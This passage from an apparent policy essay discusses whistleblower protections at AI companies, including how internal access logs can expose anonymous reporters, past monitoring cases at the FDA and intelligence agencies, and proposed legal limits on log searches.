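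Neither the state AI laws nor Grassley's bill offers whistleblowers a reward. A reward based on a share of the fine would be small under current penalties. Thirty percent of California's maximum penalty is $300,000, less than Thomas's estimate of a good AI engineer's annual pay. Larger fines would deter violations more strongly and strengthen the case for rewards.

Some former employees doubt that legal mechanisms are the main issue. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and argued that the problem lies in the companies' culture, deeper than specific rules or new laws. Thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, and adds that people determined to game a rule will succeed. Although a law can't make executives care about safety, it can discourage them from dismissing the people who do.

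### When the logs expose a whistleblower

The monitoring that catches thieves can also identify people who report danger. Suppose an employee reads an internal safety assessment and sends an anonymous complaint that quotes it. The access log shows that eight people opened the assessment that week, but only one did so an hour before the complaint arrived. A manager could in minutes identify who sent the complaint, using the same search an investigator would use to trace a stolen file.

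*Vast F.D.A. Effort Tracked E-Mails of Its Scientists* (The New York Times, 2012) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration, while investigating a leak of confidential information, began monitoring a group of its scientists who had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The monitoring software captured their messages to their lawyers and to members of Congress, and the operation collected more than 80,000 pages of documents.

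Intelligence agencies have faced the same conflict. In 2014 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that if monitoring staff came across a protected disclosure, there was no intention to report it to the agency's leaders. This is the right rule, but employees have to trust the monitoring staff to follow it.

A law could make such a promise easier to check by requiring a developer to:

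- record every search of its logs for a named employee, with the reason for the search
- get approval for the search from someone outside that employee's chain of command
- refrain from using the logs to find out who wrote a report to a protected channel, unless a court allows it
- tell staff in writing what they may say to regulators and outside evaluators
- let an outside auditor inspect a sample of the searches.

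Under California's existing rules, an employee can call the attorney general's hotline from a personal phone, which leaves nothing in the company's logs. The burden of proof also makes it risky for a company to dismiss someone soon after a report. But the employee may still need to copy a document as evidence, and the copying would appear in the logs.

A thief could try to exploit these protections by filing a safety complaint after the company caught them. The law can prevent this by protecting only the disclosure itself, as federal trade secret law does in its immunity for people who report violations. An engineer who sent one page to the attorney general and uploaded 1,000 files to a personal account would be immune for sending the page but still liable for taking the files.
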